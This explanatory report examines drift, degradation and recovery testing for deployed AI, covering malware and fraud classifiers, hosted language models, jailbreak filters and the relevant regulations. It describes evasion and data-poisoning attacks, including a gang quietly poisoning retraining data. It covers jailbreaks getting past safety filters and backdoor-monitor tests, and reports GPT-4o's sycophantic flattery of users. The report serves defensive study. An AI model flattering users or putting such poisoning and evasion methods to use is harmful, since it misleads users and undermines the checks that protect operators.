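Newer research tests defences on models that keep adapting. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector that adapts each month using many older labelled examples and a few new ones. The detector had handled ordinary drift well, but nobody had tested it against deliberate evasion.

Attackers who knew everything about the detector and could alter its input features directly succeeded every time. Attackers who could only change the malware itself and see the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained the detector further on altered examples, a defence called adversarial training. This cut the success rates to as little as 3.2% for the attackers with full knowledge and 5.1% for the others.

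Each defence worked only against the type of attack it had trained on. A stronger version of one defence reduced the 5.1% to 3.2%, but it lowered malware detection by 32% to 44% and took about 77 times as much training. Adversarial training isn't always reliable even against the intended attack. In *Online AutoML*, it did not consistently help against wrong labels.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that classifiers and drift detectors respond differently to the same attacks, so testing only the classifier isn't enough.

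A mathematical guarantee would remove the need to try every attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit on the harm from an attacker who watches the model as it updates and chooses each planted case in response. They assume that the attacker plants a fixed share of the incoming data and that every planted case falls within a permitted range.

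To see why both assumptions matter, suppose the bank keeps a running average of payment sizes, the true average is $50, and attackers supply 2% of the payments. If the system accepts values up to $1,000, they can push the long-run average to 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = $69. Lowering that limit to $200 reduces the highest average they can reach to $53.

For more general models, Bose and colleagues prove that the attacker's average harm over the long run can't exceed

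the maximum, over θ and z, of E[V(θ′)] + h(θ) − V(θ)

Here θ is the model's current settings, z is the planted case, θ′ is the settings after the next update, E is the expected value, and h(θ) is the harm the model does with settings θ. V can be any function of the settings. Once the process has settled, E[V(θ′)] and V(θ) are equal on average and cancel out, leaving only the average harm, which can't be larger than the maximum. It is difficult to find a V that makes this maximum low enough to be useful.

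Bose and colleagues use the limit to choose settings that balance ordinary performance against the worst possible harm. They have worked this out only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. The guarantee fails if attackers supply more of the data than the operator assumed.

### What a security version of the test adds

Before a security version of the test, the testers write down what the attacker wants and knows about the model, which data they can influence and how much of it, and whether they can respond to each update. An attack success rate means little without this description. In Li and colleagues' study, the same undefended detector let through 100% of one kind of attack and 13% of another.

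The testers then add hostile data during the recovery as well as at the start. Four runs on isolated copies of the system can separate the two harms that Korycki and Krawczyk describe. Suppose the bank's classifier has an F1 of 73, and the runs end like this:

| | No planted data | Planted data |
|---|---|---|
| **No real drift** | 73 (control) | 66 |
| **Real drift** | 70 (ordinary test) | 58 |

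The planted data lowered the score by seven points when there was no real drift, because they forced an unnecessary change, and by 12 points when there was real drift, because they obstructed the repair. The ordinary test would have shown only the three-point loss from 73 to 70.

The security version also tests the checks on retraining data. The agencies' guidance recommends recording where data came from, using digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes, and screening for suspicious records before every round of training. It also advises operators to protect new data and user feedback as carefully as the original training data. However, a signature can show only that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, not that the record was true. A thief's own payments would arrive through the normal channel and pass the signature check.

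Testers can plant false records and count how many get past the filter into the training set. They should also count how many genuine new cases the filter rejects, because the first examples of a new kind of fraud also look unusual. If the filter rejects 30% of these genuine cases, collecting enough for retraining takes 30 days instead of 21.

Attackers can also exploit a predictable schedule. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its content at known times, and the agencies warn that attackers can make malicious edits just before one. They cite an estimate that such edits could affect as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. They advise randomising the order of the snapshots or freezing edits long enough for review. A bank that retrains on a fixed schedule has a similar weakness. It could hold new records for a week and check them before use. If their labels take three weeks to arrive anyway, the check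 need not delay the repair.

### Is it a security test?

A degradation-and-recovery test can reasonably be called a security test. NIST includes recovery from attacks in its definition of security, and many defences do nothing once an attack has succeeded. In fraud and malware detection, adversaries cause much of the drift. The test would reveal, for example, that a bank takes 30 days to respond to new fraud, which is a security problem.

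The case against is that a model's recovery from last year's changes doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker who is studying it. Natural drift doesn't respond to the defence and may hit the model's weak points by chance, while an attacker looks for them. Zhu and colleagues searched for the most damaging data errors and showed how large the difference can be.

An attacker may also want to do damage that barely shows on the performance curve. Suppose the bank's classifier normally catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and raises 400 false alarms. One gang commits 20 of the 1,000 frauds, of which the classifier would normally catch 16. If the gang poisons the retraining data so that all 20 get through, recall falls from 80% to 78.4% and F1 from 73 to 72. If these scores normally vary by three points, the bank would conclude that the model had fully recovered.

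"Reliability test" is therefore the more accurate name unless the testers specified an adversary and let it interfere with the recovery. Even then, passing the test only shows resistance to that kind of adversary. Li and colleagues found that each of their defences failed against the other type of attack.

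## Can large language models be tested this way?

A degradation-and-recovery test also works for large language models, which generate text in response to written requests, but testers usually control less of the system. Most organisations use a model hosted on its provider's servers, so they cannot access its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and may not know when the provider changes it.

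Suppose the bank uses a hosted model to answer customers' questions. Several things around it can change:

- **Requests.** Customers start asking about a new product. This is data drift.
- **Facts.** The bank raises an interest rate, so the right answer to the same question changes. This is concept drift. A model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, and it knows little about anything later.
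- **Retrieved documents.** The bank's software finds relevant pages and adds them to each request. If it keeps supplying an old page, that is a pipeline fault.
- **Connected tools.** A program that looks up balances starts returning cents instead of dollars, which is another pipeline fault.
- **The hosted model.** The provider replaces it, alters its standing instructions or introduces a bug.

When the hosted model changes, the same requests get different answers, so the change is not drift. The bank can correct its own documents and tools, but only the provider can undo a change to the model. Until it does, the bank can only work around the problem or switch to another model.

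### What carries over from classifiers

The testers still need a baseline and a performance curve. In most classifier tests, the model stays the same while the data change, but a hosted model can change too. If the bank asks it the same questions every day, a lasting change in the score suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. To measure data drift, the bank needs new questions with known dates.

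The Tech Trenches engineering blog post *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes a public tracker that works this way. The tracker runs Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 78 hard questions every day, with a control model alongside. If both scores fall together, the fault is probably in the test.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of the 78 questions correctly, its daily score typically varies by about five points, enough to hide a three-point drop. A monthly average would be steadier, but it could miss a fault that lasted four days. Asking each question ten times a day would reduce the daily variation to about 1.6 points.

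Grading is harder too, because a good answer can take many forms. Testers often use another language model as the grader, and if that model is also hosted, its provider may change it. The performance curve would then move even though the tested model had stayed the same. The bank could check for this by saving some old answers, having staff mark them, and running the grader on them with every test. Adding graders helps less than their number suggests. Tech Trenches cites a panel of nine models from seven families that provided only about as much independent judgement as two.

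A model can also score lower because of the test's rules, such as time limits. On Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a rerun in which the newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts and the older one on 29%. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model scored seven points higher. That comparison leaves out the tasks on which the newer model was too slow, so an operator with similar time limits would still have seen a real decline.

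Without the weights, the bank can't keep a frozen copy of the model as a control or bring back a version the provider has withdrawn. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 after a US export directive. According to Tech Trenches, the model returned to the coding tool GitHub Copilot 19 days later. Customers could have restored their services sooner by switching to another company's model if they had already tested it on their own work.

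### Three episodes at model providers

Providers sometimes publish dated accounts of their own faults, which can serve as records of unplanned degradation and recovery. The table covers one episode at OpenAI and two at Anthropic.

| What changed | Began | Repaired | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made GPT-4o sycophantic | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 to 18, 2025 | 30 to 44 days |
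| A wrong setting corrupted some of Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 days |
| A bug disrupted Claude's choice of words | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, 2025 | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code received an instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |

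After an update, GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the rollout started on a Thursday and the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

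OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Users' approval was a poor check for sycophancy because people often prefer agreeable answers. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes contributed to the problem. A performance curve based on those ratings might have risen while the model got worse.

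OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This drift in requests meant that flattery could do more harm. Restoring the old model did not reverse the drift.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the misrouting initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

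Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The fault was also too rare at first for an ordinary test to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would have dropped by only 0.8 points. But a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic reported how many requests the fault affected but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can't calculate the maximum performance loss.

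A repair exposed the word-choice bug. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug.

Customers could also get the same models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% and neither of the other two faults occurred. Bedrock would have been a good control for a customer who sent identical test questions to both services, because a gap between the two scores would have been evidence of a problem with the servers rather than the model.

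The 2026 episode involved three changes to the software around the model, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and no change to the model's weights. The company had deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users preferred better answers to faster ones.

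Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce the other problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the discarded-reasoning bug hard for staff to reproduce, and finding its cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers discovered its effect only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

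A customer who had tested these models directly rather than through Claude Code would have found nothing wrong. The public tracker uses Claude Code but keeps the amount of reasoning constant, so it would have missed the March 4 change. The bank should therefore test the complete service its customers use, with the same default settings.

Most of the repairs reversed a recent change, so they took little time once engineers had found the cause. Detection and diagnosis took much longer. These records probably understate the usual detection delay, because companies can't report faults that nobody has noticed.

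### Do models get worse on later material?

Models know less about recent events. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests models on questions about world events, found fairly stable accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a notable drop for those from 2023 to 2025, around the models' cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a refusal usually does less harm than a confident wrong answer. *NeoQA* (2025) also reports a steady decline on weekly news quizzes but can't rule out that the later questions were harder.

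The evidence is mixed for tasks that depend less on news. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from research papers published over 26 months, and found no decline after the cutoff. Others had reported a decline on different questions, including programming problems, but in *Test of Time* that decline disappeared after a language model reworded the questions without changing the solutions.

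The models may have seen the older questions in training and benefited from the familiar wording. If so, the apparent decline came from early scores that were too high, as it did with the malware detectors that researchers had tested on shuffled apps. Rewording might also have changed how hard the questions were.

Results for newer models are ambiguous in the same way. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after their cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The gap ranged from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. But there were only 56 later puzzles, and only the three largest gaps were more than twice their standard error. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had seen the old puzzles or the new ones were harder.

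Testers also need to know when a model's knowledge ends, and asking the model is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated a cutoff of July 2024 for one version of DeepSeek-V3, while the model's own answer was September 2023. The paper found no cutoff date published by the developer.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, separated ageing from harder data by training a small language model on each year's web text. They measured

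ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on the test year, removes the effect of a difficult year, much as dividing by an oracle does. The extra error grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It was larger when the training text was older than the test text than the other way round.

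Two versions of GPT-5.6 were also tested on tasks with dated questions. Scores fell on later material when the models predicted scientific citations, but rose when they answered questions about the news. The news questions end in 2020, years before GPT-5.6 came out, so the rise can't show how the model's performance changed after release. It does show that a single average over many years can hide a trend.

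Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. The bank should therefore keep adding recent questions to its drift test, while leaving the daily set unchanged.

Further training on newer text can help, but the gains may be small. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), it improved five of six models' answers about events later than that text, and the average F1 gain across all six was 2.8 points. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that adding individual facts in a series of twenty updates caused forgetting and a broader loss of ability, although the updated model could still use facts given in the prompt.

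Supplying current documents with each request is therefore a safer first fix for outdated facts. The bank can test it by changing an interest rate in a copy of its documents and measuring how long the service takes to give the new rate consistently.

### How quickly do safety filters recover?

Many providers screen requests with a safety filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful ones. The filter is usually much smaller than the main model, so engineers can retrain it often. The metrics for ordinary classifiers also apply to it almost unchanged.

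Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a filter on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the next nine. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained filter caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the original.

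Retraining the filter on its own predictions worked because the attacks changed slowly. When the retrained filter faced two entirely new kinds of attack, it caught only 10% of the attempts that had produced harmful answers for one kind and 14% for the other. The drift was also partly simulated, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks came from 76 templates that the researchers sampled according to their popularity online.

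An earlier benchmark, from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), measured recovery by the number of examples a filter needs. Defences received one example of each of six kinds of attack, and a language model wrote many similar ones. After retraining on these, the best filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for new variants, while blocking only slightly more harmless requests. The benchmark assumes that someone has already recognised the first successful attacks, so it leaves out the detection delay.

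Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report recovery times from a filter in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers. When a new threat got past the filter, staff confirmed it, and software then generated examples, checked them and retrained the filter. For six threats, F1 was between 25 and 87 just before the update for each threat and between 97 and 99 after it. The final version still scored at least 96 on all six, probably because every update also included the examples from earlier rounds.

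Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. These times exclude the period before staff confirmed a threat, so full restoration took longer. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats over about two months. Staff took over the other one, which used a language with little training data, after two automatic attempts failed.

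Some operators can't retrain so often or collect enough examples. *LiSA* (2026) proposes organising occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a filter that otherwise stays the same. Such a filter can't begin to recover until a user notices a mistake and reports it.

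## What do official guidance and law ask for?

Under the US Defense Department's testing rules, the EU's AI Act and US rules for medical software, a model should keep working well after deployment. None of them sets a deadline for restoring lost performance or a standard drift to test against.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, documents what makes deployed AI hard to monitor. The report is not binding. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. It reports over 250 attendees, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, so the findings show which problems practitioners raise but not how common each one is.

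Detecting drift is one of the listed barriers, and one participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Participants also wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or repair. Missing labels are another barrier, and some declines take so long to appear that tracking them requires extra record-keeping over long periods.

Another participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and repair affects the monitoring of drift. The report leaves this question open, but it matters for any system that adapts often. If the bank retrains its fraud classifier every week, performance may stay steady while the thieves' methods change quickly. The bank would then discover how much it depends on retraining only when retraining stopped, unless it also ran a frozen copy of the classifier for comparison.

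The report has little on recovery. Participants said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly, and asked who was responsible for fixing it. Rao and colleagues record these questions but don't propose a test that would answer them.

### Military testing

The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) binds the US armed services and defence agencies. It covers the AI-enabled and autonomous systems they acquire, but excludes generative AI until test methods mature.

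The manual requires an independent test dataset that developers never see. The dataset can be real, artificial or both, and must include examples unlike the training data to show how the system copes with changing conditions. This amounts to simulated drift, although the manual doesn't specify its type, size or speed. Testers must also help evaluate any change in effectiveness that model drift causes in service.

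The manual is vaguer about what happens next. Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift" and support safeguards such as automated alerts and "capabilities to revert to prior versions or safer modes". The manual doesn't define "timely", so it's unclear whether the nine-day detection delay in the bank example would pass. It also has no instruction to time the switch to an earlier version. Testers could run a degradation-and-recovery test with what the manual already requires, by feeding the unfamiliar data to a complete system and timing the alarm and the repair.

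The manual also refers testers to the department's responsible-AI toolkit. The toolkit's checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes a pre-deployment question on whether the team has tested the system for robustness against drift and data poisoning. For systems in use, Tradewind AI tells teams to monitor sources of drift, prepare to roll back a misbehaving system, and retrain models "sufficiently and frequently enough to remain relevant". A team could truthfully tick the drift box after replaying five years of data or after altering one field in a handful of records.

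The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of an advisory report on Air Force testing, recommends something closer to a degradation test. In a backdoor attack, an adversary poisons the training data so that the model fails only when a particular trigger appears. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the committee recommends a monitor that detects falling performance during operation. It also recommends that testers make the model fail with a simulated backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects the failure.

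The committee asks only whether the monitor detects the failure, but testers could also measure how long detection takes. The recommended backdoor test ends with the alarm and doesn't include a repair. It also produces an abrupt failure, while the committee says that distribution shifts are often gradual, as when dirt builds up on a sensor. A monitor could pass this test and still miss a slow decline, so the Air Force would need to test for both abrupt and gradual failures.

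### Security guides

RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, a page of voluntary guidance in its 2026 guide to AI security, describes resilience testing as checking how well a system withstands and recovers from failures. This is close to NIST's meaning of resilience. Testers simulate incidents such as server crashes and network outages, and operators build in automatic recovery. But the page doesn't mention drift or set a recovery time. The bank's fraud service could pass every outage test while its classifier missed most new frauds, because the servers would still respond promptly.

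One of RAND's suggestions, releasing a new model to a small group of users first (a canary release), would help with the repair itself. For large language models, however, the page recommends scoring whether answers stay within intended limits under hostile prompts, which measures robustness rather than recovery.

The software-security foundation OWASP also publishes a voluntary guide, the *AI Testing Guide*. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. One of the 32 tests OWASP lists is called "Testing for Robustness to New Data". OWASP groups it with the tests for evasion and poisoning, and so treats performance on new data as a matter for security testers. None of the 32 titles mentions recovery.

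Australia gives its government agencies firmer instructions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* says that agencies "must" test safety measures by injecting faults, including incorrect inputs. They must also test reliability with extended stress tests that simulate unusual cases and extreme conditions. An agency could meet both criteria with simulated drift, but neither mentions drift or sets a recovery time. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners names data drift as a risk once a system is in use.

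### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The main duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore apply to a bank's lending model but not to its fraud classifier.

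A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in its environment. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Cybersecurity measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as data poisoning and evasion.

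A separate rule requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. A lending model could create such a loop if engineers retrained it only on approved loans, because that data would exclude the applicants it wrongly rejected.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention drift. Its requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their life implies that providers must deal with drift, but they could do so without simulating it. Two other articles would support measuring a fall in performance. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance, and Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data after release. Neither includes a time for restoring performance.

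Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, as reported in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the start date for systems listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 15 is in section 2.

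AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws has until August 2, 2028 to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the delay should allow time to finish the technical standards. Those standards could specify how to test for drift, which the article does not cover.

### Medical devices in the United States

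The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, such as a classifier that reads chest X-rays. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", so that the manufacturer can make them without another submission. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their benefits and risks.

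An authorised plan for future changes can shorten restoration time. Suppose hospitals install new scanners, the classifier gets worse, and its manufacturer needs 30 days to collect labels, retrain the model and validate it. If a review took another 90 days, restoration would take 120 days, or 30 with an authorised plan that covers retraining for new scanners. An unforeseen change, such as a new disease, might fall outside the plan and need the full review.

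The plan also sets criteria that an updated model must meet, which work as a minimum recovery level. But it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to repair the model by a certain date or to simulate drift beforehand. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. Changes don't need a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The agency noted that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how respondents "define and respond to performance degradation". It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics, a focus that favours live monitoring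 over simulated tests.

Comments on the FDA's request closed on December 1, 2025. The request was for discussion only and proposed no policy, but it fits a longer change in the agency's approach. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the agency moved from an early idea for a special pathway for adaptive algorithms to recommendations that cover a device's whole life.

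### How the documents compare

| Document | Whom it binds | Simulated drift | Measured fall | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Nobody | No | Discusses baselines and thresholds | No |
| Department of Defense manual | Armed services and defence agencies | Yes, as unfamiliar test data | Yes | No, but requires support for reverting to earlier versions |
| Tradewind AI checklist | Guidance for defence projects | Asks whether the team tested for drift | No set measure | No |
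| National Academies | Nobody | A simulated attack | Checks that the monitor notices | Not in the recommended test |
| RAND | Nobody | No, only outages and other failures | Not for drift | Recovery from failures, with no target |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No | Requires stated accuracy and consistent performance | No |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturers that choose to use one | No | Tests each updated model | A minimum level, but no deadline |
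| FDA request | Nobody | No | Asks how others define it | Asks how others respond |

The documents mostly cover the degradation half of a degradation-and-recovery test. The two that come closest to covering recovery address different parts of it. The Defense Department asks for a way to return to an earlier model, while the FDA asks for evidence that the new model is good enough.

### Should there be a standard target?

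An auditor could check whether a deadline was met, which is not possible with words like "timely" and "appropriate". Regulators already set recovery times in other fields. Under international principles published in 2012, critical computer systems for payments and clearing should resume operation within two hours of a disruption. A deadline could also justify spending money on monitoring. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and that AI makers and deployers had little incentive to worry about harm to the people affected.

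An operator can restart a server without waiting for labels, but a bank whose fraud labels take 21 days to arrive can't meet a 14-day deadline by retraining on them. For an intrusion detector that becomes much less effective within two weeks, a 30-day deadline would be nearly useless. Rao and colleagues list this dependence on the use case as a barrier to common monitoring tools. They also cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

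A tight deadline could also make repairs worse. The bank might skip validation to save four days, or immediately retrain a model when the problem was a pipeline fault.

A standard drift scenario would let buyers compare two products after the same disturbance. Workshop participants raised the main objection, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people try to score well on it. If regulators published the scenario, developers could train for it. Keeping the test data secret, as the Defense Department does, reduces this problem. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. A committee might likewise choose a scenario because it is easy to simulate. For example, it might choose blurred images, which are much easier to produce than a new kind of fraud.

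There is a stronger case for standardising the test method than for setting a single target. Regulators could define the baseline, the performance level that counts as restored and when timing starts, then require operators to declare their own targets before the test. RAND's 2024 shelf-life calculation works roughly this way, since each organisation chooses the minimum performance it needs.

Separate targets for containing the damage and restoring the model would also help. The bank might promise to send doubtful payments to human reviewers within a day and to restore the classifier within 30 days. Switching to reviewers needs no new labels, so a regulator could reasonably set one containment deadline for a whole industry. The clock should start when the drift begins, because a deadline that ran from the alarm would reward an operator for noticing late. A regulator could enforce this deadline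 reliably only in a test, where the testers know when the drift began.
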